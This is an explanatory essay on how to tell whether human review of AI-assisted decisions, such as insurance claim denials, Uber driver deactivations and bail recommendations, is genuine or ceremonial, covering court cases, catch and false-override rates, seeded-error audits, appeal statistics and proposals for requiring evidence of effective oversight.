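Dutch civil procedure normally requires the party who asserts something to prove it, while the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies. Lecture slides on the Leiden University law blog Zwenneblog (2023) raise the question of whether the GDPR rule partly reverses the Dutch one.

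The district court accepted Uber's explanation in 2021, which effectively left the drivers to disprove Uber's account of what had happened in an office in Kraków. The appeal judges expected Uber to support its explanation with evidence, which is more reasonable because Uber had the records or could have kept them.

Besides the right to request their personal data, drivers have a right under the GDPR to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three Amsterdam judgments, explains that this right requires companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. Companies can't withhold all of this information by claiming that their algorithms are trade secrets.

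But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. A driver who suspects his review was token must therefore show that it was to get the explanation, and he may need the explanation to show it. Metikoš argues that the law's wording allows a broader right, and notes that Austria's data protection authority granted such a request in 2020 for a decision that wasn't fully automated. Even a full explanation of the algorithm wouldn't show whether the reviewer opened the file.

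These rights can be hard to use. In December 2023 the Dutch authority fined Uber partly because it gave drivers their data in a form that wasn't easily accessible and provided the guidance notes only in English (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023)).

American plaintiffs can obtain much more information about the reviewers, but only if their case survives long enough. In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs had to show that the evidence they wanted was relevant, and the company then had to show that it was irrelevant or too burdensome to produce. The judge's order came in March 2026, more than two years after the complaint. The judge also rejected UnitedHealth's attempt to identify only the physicians who had reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims. Records from thousands of patients can reveal a routine that a few cases can't.

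### Why are there so few cases?

Published decisions that depend on whether a human review was real seem to be rare. Even the largest penalty here, the Dutch data protection authority's fine of nearly €825 million against Uber over European incidents between 2018 and 2022, did not depend on that question. *Automated decisions*, by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case with the Dutch authority, says the Dutch authority objected to a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber disputes part of this, saying it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

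A pending collective claim against Uber takes the same approach. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a foundation representing drivers in seven countries alleges that Uber sets their pay and allocates rides with no human intervention. Using trip data that drivers obtained through access requests, its economists provisionally estimate that 48% of drivers in their Dutch data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. Access requests can thus be useful when many people pool the results. But the estimate concerns pay, and the claim doesn't depend on whether a reviewer was careful.

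Weak detection explains the shortage of cases more plausibly than widespread compliance, which the ICO's findings on recruitment make hard to believe. Customers rarely learn how their reviewer worked, and few will sue to find out. The Uber drivers had support from a union and a data-rights organisation. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the SCHUFA judgment treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so regulators needn't wait for a complaint. But they still need access to the company to see how its reviewers work.

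Claimants and regulators also have reason to choose other grounds. If an authority can prove that no person took part, it doesn't have to argue about how much attention a person paid. In the UnitedHealth case, Medicare law left the patients with few claims except those based on the contract. If another insurer's documents promised only that it "may use human review", a similar claim would be much harder to bring, even if its physicians worked in the same way.

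The easiest way for a company to avoid an accusation that no human took part is to add a person who signs. A large fine for having no reviewer may therefore produce more ceremonial reviewers, unless courts ask for evidence of what the reviewer does, as the Amsterdam appeal judges did.

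## What measurements show whether a human review is real?

The override rate is weak evidence by itself, but an insurer that has to prove its reviewers do more than sign off on AI decisions would probably start with it, because its software already records every override.

Suppose the insurer has improved its AI, which now gets 5% of claims wrong instead of 10%. In a batch of 10,000 claims, 500 recommendations are wrong. How many wrong results remain depends on the reviewer:

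| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Overrides at random | 500 | 25 | 475 | 950 |
| Overrides selectively | 400 | 350 | 50 | 200 |

The reviewer who overrides at random changes the most decisions and nearly doubles the number of mistakes.

### When review reduces errors

The catch rate (*H*) and the false-override rate (*F*) are more informative. If the AI gets a share *p* of all claims wrong, the reviewer corrects a share *pH* and spoils a share (1 − *p*)*F*. Review therefore reduces errors only if

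*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*

When the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, *H* must be more than 19 times *F*, because there are 19 correct recommendations for each wrong one. At an error rate of 1%, *H* must be more than 99 times *F*.

The selective reviewer has a catch rate of 70% and a false-override rate of about 0.5% (50 of 9,500). Her catch rate is 133 times her false-override rate, so she would be useful even if the AI were wrong only 1% of the time. The reviewer who overrides at random has a rate of 5% on both measures, so he does more harm than good unless the AI is wrong more than half the time.

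The careful reviewer from the original queue overrides 60% of wrong results and 2% of correct ones, a ratio of 30. That is high enough to reduce total errors when the AI gets 5% of claims wrong, but not when it gets 1% wrong. In a batch of 10,000 claims with 100 errors, she would correct 60 and spoil 198 correct results, leaving 238 wrong. She passes the counterfactual test, but the insurer would have only 100 errors without her. A sensible reviewer might avoid this by overriding less readily as the AI improved.

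The condition assumes that each claim has only two possible outcomes, so overriding a wrong decision always produces the right one. If the insurer can also pay part of a claim, a reviewer can replace one wrong decision with another. The condition also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, which few patients would agree with.

Suppose a wrong denial does three times as much harm as a wrong payment. In the original queue, 40 of the 200 proposed denials were wrong, so there were four correct denials for every wrong one. If both mistakes were equally harmful, *H* would have to be more than four times *F* for reviewing the denials to reduce harm. With wrong denials three times as harmful, *H* only has to be more than about 1.3 times *F*. Of the 800 proposed payments, 60 were wrong. Overriding a correct payment produces a wrong denial, so *H* would have to be more than 37 times *F* there.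 If the careful reviewer's *H* is 30 times her *F* in both groups, the insurer should ask her to check the denials but not the payments.

### Ability and caution

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing reviewers with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a real signal from noise. The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from *response bias*, how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence.

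Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains how to calculate the two. Each claim gives the reviewer some impression that the AI may be wrong. The impression is stronger on average for wrong recommendations, but the two groups overlap, so she has to choose how strong it must be before she overrides. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of the same width, sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations:

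*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For the random reviewer, *H* and *F* are equal, so his sensitivity is 0. For the selective reviewer, *z*(0.70) is 0.52 and *z*(0.0053) is −2.56, which gives a sensitivity of about 3.1. The careful reviewer's sensitivity is about 2.3.

A simple accuracy score mixes sensitivity with bias. Wixted compares two people who try to recognise faces they saw earlier. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. The other's figures are 98% and 50%. Both have a sensitivity of 2.0, but the second person is more willing to answer "yes", and so is right only 74% of the time, compared with 84% for the first.

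The distinction helps an employer decide what to change. The hurried reviewer caught five of 100 errors and changed none of the 900 correct results. The formula doesn't work with a rate of zero, so suppose she changed one. Her sensitivity is then about 1.4, which means she can partly tell good recommendations from bad ones but overrides only the most obvious mistakes.

If her manager told her to override more, and she became less cautious until she caught 60 of the 100 errors, she would also spoil about 111 correct results. That would leave about 151 wrong results, compared with 100 from the AI alone. Her reluctance is reasonable given how little she can see in the time she has. She first needs better sensitivity, and the obstacles that Gaube and colleagues list, such as poor screens and too little time to look at the evidence, may be the place to start. Removing a ten-minute form for each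 override would mostly make her less cautious, which would help only if she could already recognise the errors.

Langer and colleagues apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but an organisation must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose the AI requests extra documents more often from patients in poor districts because clinics there send incomplete files. One reviewer might flag this as unequal treatment, while another might accept it as a consistent rule. Until the insurer decides which standard applies, it can't score either response, because the flag could be a hit or a false alarm.

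### What an organisation can record

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, lists measures that EU institutions can use to assess their own oversight. The EDPS doesn't intend it as a formal test of compliance. An insurer could use many of the same measures, but some give much more information about *H* and *F* than others.

| Measure in the checklist | Catch rate (*H*) | False-override rate (*F*) |
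|---|---|---|
| Reaction times and a maximum workload | Can show that careful review was impossible | No direct information |
| Override frequency | Sets an upper limit if the number of errors is known | Sets an upper limit |
| Planted anomalies | Yes, for errors of the kind planted | Only if the test includes correct outputs |
| Independent review by a second person | Yes, except for errors both people miss | Yes, with the same weakness |
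| Tests without the automated system | Measures skill, not use of that skill | Measures skill, not use of that skill |
| Sampled decision logs | Yes, if the auditor can establish the right answers | Yes, on the same condition |
| Appeals | Limited to people who object | Limited to people who object |

Time per case is most useful when it is very short, as with Cigna's 1.2 seconds. A reviewer who has a file open for six minutes may not be reading it, and if her employer sets a minimum time, she can wait before she clicks. Published response times are even less informative. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers typically answered standard requests in about a day. That period runs from request to answer, so it could include a day in a queue followed by a few seconds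 of review.

A high override rate is as hard to interpret as a low one. Baldini points out that it may result from a badly tuned system, poor training or a confusing screen.

The EDPS also warns that a system's design is defective if it often needs human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. An organisation shouldn't put such a system into use until it has dealt with the risks. In the batch of 10,000 claims, the selective reviewer leaves 200 wrong results. An AI with a 2% error rate would leave the same number without review, so the insurer may do better to repair the software than to rely on the reviewer.

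The checklist doesn't define "frequent". A perfect reviewer of the original queue would override 10% of recommendations, which might be enough to count against the system. Managers would then have a reason to discourage overrides if they want to keep the system, or to encourage them if they want the review to look independent. An insurer should therefore record its override rate but not set a target, which reviewers could meet without reading a file.

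### Seeded errors

The most direct way to estimate a catch rate is to place recommendations known to be wrong in the reviewer's queue. The EDPS recommends doing this regularly and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, if the test can be run without harming individuals or the reviewers' performance. The insurer would need to remove the test claims before any letter or payment goes out.

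A reviewer who catches all 60 seeded errors may still have a true miss rate above zero. If her miss rate were 5%, she would have about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60, so the 95% upper bound on her miss rate is about 5%. If she caught 36 of the 60, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 71%.

A much smaller test, which the insurer could run in an afternoon, can identify a very poor review. A reviewer with a 5% catch rate has about a 91% chance of catching at most one of ten seeded errors, while a reviewer with a 60% catch rate would almost always catch at least two.

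These calculations apply only to errors like the seeded ones. Planting a claim for a child's hip replacement under a pensioner's name tests whether the reviewer notices absurd errors. Past mistakes are more realistic, but they include only the ones somebody found. The auditor could instead take a claim that the insurer rightly paid and alter the AI's summary so that it misstates the contents of the surgeon's letter, an error the real system sometimes makes. But this method still tests only the kinds of mistakes the auditor has thought of.

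Seeding can also make errors unusually common. Adding 60 errors to a batch of 10,000 claims makes little difference if the batch already contains 500, but if it contains only ten, errors become seven times as frequent. Since rare errors are easier to miss, the reviewer might do better during the test than afterwards. If the insurer keeps seeding errors, the improvement may last. The EDPS lists planted anomalies as a way to keep reviewers vigilant as well as to test them.

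A test that includes only errors can't measure false overrides. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 60. Wixted says that researchers surprisingly often test people on only one kind of item. The auditor therefore also needs many recommendations known to be correct, because even a small false-override rate does damage. It takes about 300 correct claims with no overrides to conclude, with the same 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

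Managers can easily spoil the test by telling the team which week it will run. Reviewers may also learn to recognise invented customers or reused files. The insurer can reduce this risk by scattering test claims throughout the year and keeping the list away from anyone whose bonus depends on the score.

It is still worth telling reviewers afterwards what they missed. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), people who learn the correct answer after each case can better judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. The next test needs different errors, or it would measure memory.

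### A blind second opinion

Using real claims avoids the problem of artificial errors, but the insurer has to find out which decisions were right. It could give a sample of the claims to a second reviewer who sees neither the AI's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. If she saw either one, she might stay too close to it, as the Greek teachers did.

The second reviewer will make mistakes too. Suppose the AI got 25 of 500 claims from the batch wrong, and the second reviewer checks all 500 and misjudges 2% of them at random. She will disagree with the AI on about 34 claims, but the AI will be right on nine or ten of those. If the first reviewer catches 60% of the real errors, that reviewer will have overridden only about 15 of the 34, and so will appear to have a catch rate of 44%.

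Shared mistakes distort the result in the opposite direction. Suppose both reviewers learned the job in a department that treats all reconstructive surgery as cosmetic, and ten of the 25 errors concern that surgery. If the first reviewer catches only the other 15, her true catch rate is 60%. But a second reviewer who misses the same ten will find only the 15 errors she corrected, and report a catch rate of 100%.

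A third reviewer can settle disagreements, which deals with the random mistakes. The EDPS calls for a documented tie-breaker and wants organisations to record how often reviewers agree. Neither measure will catch the ten surgery claims, because the reviewers agreed on them. For those, the insurer would need someone with different training, such as a surgeon from outside the company.

*Using machine bias to measure human bias* (2024) explains that researchers can rarely measure people's error rates for different groups because they lack trustworthy correct answers to compare the decisions with. An algorithm's developers usually have labels to check it against, although those labels may be wrong.

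Auditors can combine this method with the EDPS's suggestion to sample decision logs. The EDPS gives 10% as an example rate and wants the sample to include different outcomes, which for the insurer means payments as well as denials. A 10% sample of the batch would contain about 50 of the AI's errors, enough to roughly estimate the catch rate. But if the auditor only confirms that each log contains a signature and a reason, even checking the whole batch would not measure the quality of the review.

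### Can the reviewer still do the job alone?

The checklist also recommends that organisations periodically test the decisions people make without the automated system. Such a test could reveal a loss of skill like the one the Polish colonoscopy doctors may have experienced, or show that a new employee never learned to decide a claim alone.

Testing reviewers without the AI can't show whether they use their skill when a recommendation is on the screen. Some physicians in the heart-sound experiment gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed, and a test without the AI would not have detected this. The hurried claims reviewer might also do well in a quiet room with six minutes per file, but at her desk she has 72 seconds.

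The insurer can learn more by giving reviewers similar claims with and without the AI's recommendation. If they recognise 70% of wrong denials on their own but only 30% when the AI recommends denial, the recommendation or the way the screen presents it is probably misleading them. If they recognise 30% either way, they need training or better information. Both tests need the same time limit, or the comparison will mix the effect of the AI with the effect of time pressure.

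### What appeals can't show

Appeals seem to be an independent check that insurers already pay for. Medicare Advantage insurers, such as UnitedHealth, publish figures on prior authorization. KFF found that the largest of them denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed.

The share of all denials that were mistakes may be lower than two-thirds, because most people don't appeal and those who do may have unusually strong cases. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly denied patients appeal and only 5% of the others do, the insurer receives 95 appeals, and 50 of them should succeed. That is more than half of the appeals, although only a tenth of the denials were wrong.

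The 2025 figures don't include the number of appeals. Earlier figures do, but they still leave a wide range for the share of denials that would be overturned if people appealed every one. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports 4.1 million full or partial denials, of which people appealed 11.5%. Insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 9% of all denials. If none of the other 88.5% would have been overturned, the share is 9%, and if all of them would have been, it is 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but the appeal figures alone can't narrow the range.

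A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. As KFF notes, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In that case, the reviewer's decision would have been reasonable given the file she had. The figures also include decisions that AI did not contribute to.

Comparing insurers by their reversal rates is no easier. In 2025 Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials, and Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%. Centene's first reviews may have been worse, its appeals staff may have been more willing to admit mistakes, or its patients may have appealed only when they were almost sure to win. If an insurer's appeal reviewers sign whatever the first reviewer decided, the insurer will report a very low reversal rate.

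A high reversal rate can be a sign of a more careful appeals process. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested, according to KFF, that this encourages insurers to look closely at the first appeal. The automatic review may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturn more denials than insurers in Medicaid managed care, the public programme for people on low incomes, which has no such review and had a reversal rate of 47%.

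Appeals are more useful for finding particular faults. If reversals of knee-surgery denials double in the month after a software update, the insurer should check all recent knee-surgery denials, including those nobody appealed. Baldini similarly argues that repeated successful appeals should lead an organisation to fix the process as well as the individual decisions.

### Human alone, AI alone and both together

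To find out whether combining a person with an AI was a good idea, an organisation has to compare their joint decisions with those each would make alone. A reviewer's catch rate doesn't show this. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues made this comparison in a real court.

Researchers including the Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai ran the experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. When police arrest someone there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The computer calculated the recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen half. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

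The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it. Seeing it reduced this to about 25%. The recommendations were generally harsher than the judge's decisions. In cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, it was cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge imposed cash bail on 25%.

Finding out who was right is hard. If a judge releases someone unconditionally, researchers can see whether that person commits a new crime, but if the judge imposes bail, they can't know what would have happened without it. This is called the *selective labels problem* because the decision determines which outcomes researchers can see.

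Randomisation partly solves this problem. Because chance determined in which cases the judge saw the recommendation, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Suppose the judge released 520 such people per 1,000 cases without the recommendation and 500 with it. The judge must then have imposed unnecessary bail on about 20 more people per 1,000 cases when the recommendation was shown. The researchers can calculate this difference without knowing the total number of unnecessary bail decisions in either group.

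In the real experiment, the judge's error rate did not differ significantly with and without the recommendation. The researchers also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended bail and those where it recommended release, and found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it correctly.

No group of defendants had their bail set by the tool alone, so for that comparison the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results. They still concluded that following the tool automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions, with or without the tool's advice. For new crimes, the judge alone was the better choice if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then offends. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive, and they didn't favour the tool at any ratio the researchers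 tried.

So the judge seems to have been a real check on a harsh tool, but the tool didn't detectably help the judge. An override rate of 25% couldn't have shown either, because a judge could reach that rate by correcting the tool's mistakes or by adding new ones.

The results are provisional, since they cover only about 40% of the cases in the experiment. They also come from one county. The same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation, so seeing it in some cases might have influenced decisions in others. The researchers limited the analysis to first arrests partly to reduce this risk. They also assume that whether a bail decision is correct depends only on how the person would behave if released, which leaves out any other reason a judge might have.

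The tool is also much simpler than most systems now called AI. Imai (2025), in slides for a talk on the experiment, says it isn't really AI because it adds up points for age and criminal history. The researchers therefore used Llama 3, an open-source language model, to decide the same cases from the same inputs. It would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did, but newer models are better, so this is poor evidence about what a current system would do.

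An insurer could run a similar experiment by hiding the AI's recommendation from reviewers on a random sample of claims. The insurer has an advantage over the court because an expert can reread a claim whether or not it was paid. If reviewers alone get 8% of claims wrong, the AI alone gets 5% wrong and the two together get 3% wrong, the review is worth having. If the two together also get 5% wrong, the reviewers add no accuracy, even if they work hard and disagree with the AI every day. The bankers in the German savings-bank experiment were in roughly that position.

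### Reasons, respect and the chance to object

Measures of accuracy show only whether the result was right, not whether the letter explaining it was clear or true. A review could halve the error rate while every customer still gets a letter they can't understand. A letter could also be clear but give false reasons.

The insurer could check whether customers understand the reasons by asking a sample of them which fact decided the claim and what evidence might change the result. To test whether the stated reason was the real one, an auditor could change the fact that supposedly decided the claim. For example, if a denial letter gives the billing code as the reason, the auditor could send the reviewer the same file some weeks later, under another name and with a code the policy covers. If she denies it again and nothing else in the file justifies the denial, the code probably wasn't her real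 reason.

Respect is harder to measure. Customers who receive money will think better of the process, so the insurer should compare people with the same outcome. It could phone a random sample of customers whose claims it proposes to deny, and later ask everyone it denied whether they felt someone had considered their circumstances.

But a skilled caller can make people feel heard without changing anything, as a manager can with pseudo voice, so the insurer should also test whether reviewers use what customers tell them. An auditor could put a decisive fact, such as a failed earlier operation, only in the customer's statement and see whether the reviewer looks for the records that would confirm it. If she never does, her calls with customers probably don't affect her decisions.

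The ability to contest a decision needs its own test, because it depends on whether customers can use the appeal process as well as on who hears the appeal. The EDPS checklist includes accessible appeals and plain-language explanations, but an insurer can offer both without knowing whether they work. To find out, it could randomly vary the wording of denial letters and count how many wrongly denied customers appeal and win with each version. A blind second review would first have to identify the wrongly denied customers, and the insurer should then pay them all, whether or not they appealed.

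An auditor could also submit two test appeals against the same wrong denial, one with the surgeon's letter that was missing and one with an irrelevant document. A reviewer who reads the files should pay the first and ask for more evidence on the second. A reviewer who rejects both is probably protecting the original decision. If the reviewer pays both, they may have learned that paying is quicker than reading.

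## How can outsiders tell whether their trust is warranted?

An insurer can plant errors in its own review queue to learn how many its reviewers catch. Its customers and most of its employees can't run that test, so they have to judge the review by signs such as a signature, a certificate or a colleague's story.

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe this kind of judgement in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which builds on psychologists' research into how people judge one another's personalities. People can't observe extraversion directly, so they infer it from cues such as wearing colourful clothes and talking a lot. Similarly, they can't observe how trustworthy a system actually is, so they form a perception of it from cues, and that perception may be wrong.

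The model concerns AI systems, but it also applies to a claims department. Suppose the insurer measures its reviewers' catch rate every year. The figure is a *relevant* cue because it rises and falls with the quality of the review. It is *available* to customers only if the insurer publishes it. A customer must *detect* it, which is unlikely if it appears deep in the annual report. Finally, she must *utilise* it correctly. She might judge a 60% catch rate as if it were an exam mark and think it poor, or ignore it because the insurer once paid her own claim quickly. Schlicker and colleagues cite research suggesting that lay people give a few personal experiences more weight than large-scale tests.

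In the model, trustworthiness is also relative to a person's own standards. The reviewer with the savings bonus corrected many wrong payments but no wrong denials, so the insurer's finance director might sincerely call her work reliable. His praise would be a "secondary cue", a sign based on someone else's assessment, and a customer who relied on it would unknowingly adopt his standards.

Even a careful reader of good evidence can be wrong. Suppose an auditor reports a 60% catch rate in January, and the insurer doubles the reviewers' workload in June. If a customer relies on the January figure in July, Schlicker and colleagues would call her judgement justified, because she used the available cues properly, but inaccurate. They suggest giving some cues an expiry date.

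### A label and a test

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns of prominent cues that shape people's trust without reflecting how trustworthy a system is. A "human reviewed" label could easily be such a cue. It is evidence of a real review only if insurers that do real reviews use it more often than insurers that do ceremonial ones.

Suppose a customer thinks her insurer's review is equally likely to be real or ceremonial. If 95% of insurers with real reviews print the label and 90% of those with ceremonial reviews do too, the chance that a labelled review is real is

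0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

She has learned almost nothing. Now suppose an independent auditor tests the reviewers, and 90% of real reviews pass but only 10% of ceremonial ones. If her insurer passes, the chance that its review is real is

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%

The answer also depends on how suspicious she was to begin with.

| What the customer learns | Chance of a real review, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
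|---|---|---|
| The insurer prints the label | 51% | 21% |
| The insurer doesn't print the label | 33% | 11% |
| The reviewers pass the test | 90% | 69% |
| The reviewers fail the test | 10% | 3% |

These rates are invented, but they illustrate why more reassurance of the same kind hardly helps. Matching one passed test would take about 41 independent labels like this one, and an insurer's letters, website and annual report are probably not independent, since they likely come from the same department.

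Outsiders can learn more from a missing human-review label than from a printed one. This gives insurers with ceremonial reviews a reason to print the label, and the more of them do, the less outsiders can learn from seeing it.

### What each audience can see

Employees are best placed to see whether review is real. A claims reviewer at an insurer knows her daily target and whether a colleague who often overrode the AI lost a bonus. The insurer can't easily fake these signs for its own staff. But the signs are better evidence that review is ceremonial than that it is real, because even when a reviewer has time to read the files, her colleagues don't know how many errors she misses. Employees may also be afraid to tell outsiders what they know.

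Customers see their own case, the reasons in the decision letter and perhaps an appeal. A customer can learn a little more by giving the reviewer something specific to answer. If she writes that an earlier operation failed and the reply discusses that operation, somebody may have read her letter, although a language model could produce the same reply.

A customer can also ask who will hear her appeal. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends verifying that a different person really re-examines the case. It also recommends checking more than the number of appeals, because some people may fear that objecting will count against them. Other evidence includes accessibility tests, processing times and whether the same errors recur, most of which a single customer can't collect.

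Regulators can demand records, but some are much more useful than others. Suppose the insurer's log shows that reviewer 14 confirmed a denial at 10:42. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the AI Act's recording duty and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. To show that, the insurer's log would at least have to link the reviewer's click to the evidence on her screen and the actions open to her. The paper treats even a well-structured record only as evidence towards compliance.

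Regulators can also test the reviewers, and employees could help design the test. If reviewers say they never have time to open scanned letters, regulators should plant errors that only a scanned letter would reveal.

### Trust in other people

Most customers will have to rely on somebody who has seen more than they have. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven people who work on AI systems and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions. Five of the second group had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services. Both groups thought trust in an AI system depends heavily on trust in the people around it, such as those who build or use it.

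One job applicant distrusted the combination of human and machine because nobody had defined their roles, and would have preferred either one alone. This is one person's view, but it suggests another reason the label "human-supervised" may not reassure people. An insurer could at least explain who decides what.

Many interviewees thought certification would increase trust, but five of the seven affected people cared who issued the certificate. Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues also found, in *Trustworthy enough?*, that third parties' involvement in developing and testing AI strongly influenced how people judged medical systems based on language models. A respected certifier can therefore do a lot of good, or a lot of harm if it certifies ceremonial reviews.

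In the interviews, three of the people who worked on AI stressed openness about how their teams operate, which none of the affected people mentioned in connection with trust. They wanted to be able to influence the decision. The loan applicant, for example, wanted to tell the system, "Hey, but look at this and that." This fits the earlier finding that the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer.

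One AI practitioner would assume that trust was intact as long as people used the system without too many complaints. Another pointed out that people may follow a recommendation because they have no alternative. The second view seems to fit insurance customers better, since they can't easily change insurer in the middle of an illness.

Vereschak and colleagues recruited participants partly through friends and colleagues, and four of the seven affected people had backgrounds in computing or engineering. Such a small, unrepresentative sample can show what reasons people give for their trust, but not how common those reasons are.

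### Evidence before adoption

If people must rely on evidence from others, a law could require that evidence before an organisation starts using AI. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) proposes this for governments. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. In his view, the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and to blame its operators when it fails.

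Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, but also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies that supplied the technology more responsible.

Under his proposal, a government agency would first have to explain in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. It should rule out uses that violate basic rights, however accurate the algorithm is. It should then consider how reliable the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances, and so needs human discretion. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. If the algorithm is reliable and the decision needs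 little discretion, the agency can rely mostly on it. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm would help them.

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can oversee it. Researchers would first run quick experiments on laypeople to find problems, then test the people who would do the job. After adoption, the agency would continue to monitor those people, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

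Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal and respond to public comments.

Green would presume that human oversight is ineffective until an agency proves otherwise, which is like starting from 20% in the table instead of 50%. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County and the judge in Dane County do seem to have been useful checks on their tools. But an agency can't know in advance that its own reviewers will do as well, so asking for evidence is reasonable even if many would.

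The experiments before adoption may be less useful than the monitoring afterwards, because claims examiners in a laboratory don't face their usual workload. Green's proposal also covers only governments. City councils don't vote on private insurers' software, although an insurance regulator could do a similar job.

### Distrust by design

Johann Laux, whose proposal to test overseers the EDPS relayed, builds on Green's approach with an idea from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that people can trust democratic institutions partly because those institutions are built on distrust. Elections and independent courts, for instance, protect citizens from officials who turn out to be incompetent or corrupt. Laux similarly starts from the assumption that reviewers and auditors may lack the necessary skill or have bad incentives. He proposes six principles, mainly for public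 institutions, which could apply to the claims queue like this:

| Principle | What it could mean for the insurer | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | It must produce evidence that its reviewers can do the job | People may disagree about what counts as a good result |
| Periodical mandates | It must change auditors regularly | New auditors have less experience |
| Collective decisions | Three examiners decide the hardest claims | Groups can amplify their members' mistakes |
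| Limited competence of institutions | No single body controls all the checks | Power may pass to a less skilled body |
| Justiciability and accountability | Customers can challenge a failed review on appeal or in court | They need to know how the review failed |
| Transparency | It publishes how the review works and how well reviewers perform | Customers must be able to understand it |

"Competence" in the fourth principle means an institution's legal powers, not its skill.

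Laux expects the principles to help with bad incentives but is less certain that they will improve skill, which seems right. Changing the insurer's auditors won't help the hurried reviewer recognise more errors, but it will make it harder for the insurer to hide how few she catches. Collective decisions could improve accuracy, although Laux thinks two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling judgements. That is a weakness of the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match. His argument is theoretical, so it doesn't estimate how much any of the principles would help.

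Distrust by design could also damage employees' trust. If the insurer punishes reviewers for poor test results, they will have reason to warn each other about the tests, so the insurer should first look for faults in their working conditions.

### Paperwork or performance?

Some tools for checking compliance with the AI Act focus on whether an organisation has made oversight possible. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks such as whether a person can take manual control, the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements and the system records its actions. It also lists an assessment of whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. This could test how well operators perform if the assessor watches them deal with errors, but it could be a formality if the assessor only checks that there is a stop button.

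*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a checklist for companies that use language models in hiring. Its questions on oversight include who is responsible, when they step in, what information they receive and whether their training is adequate. An employer whose recruiters approve nearly everything might still have good answers to all of these.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* comes closer to examining performance. It rejects a declaration of oversight as proof and asks for correction rates, reasons for rejecting outputs, time spent and reviews of individual cases. An auditor who collected all of this would still have to find out which of the AI's outputs were wrong.

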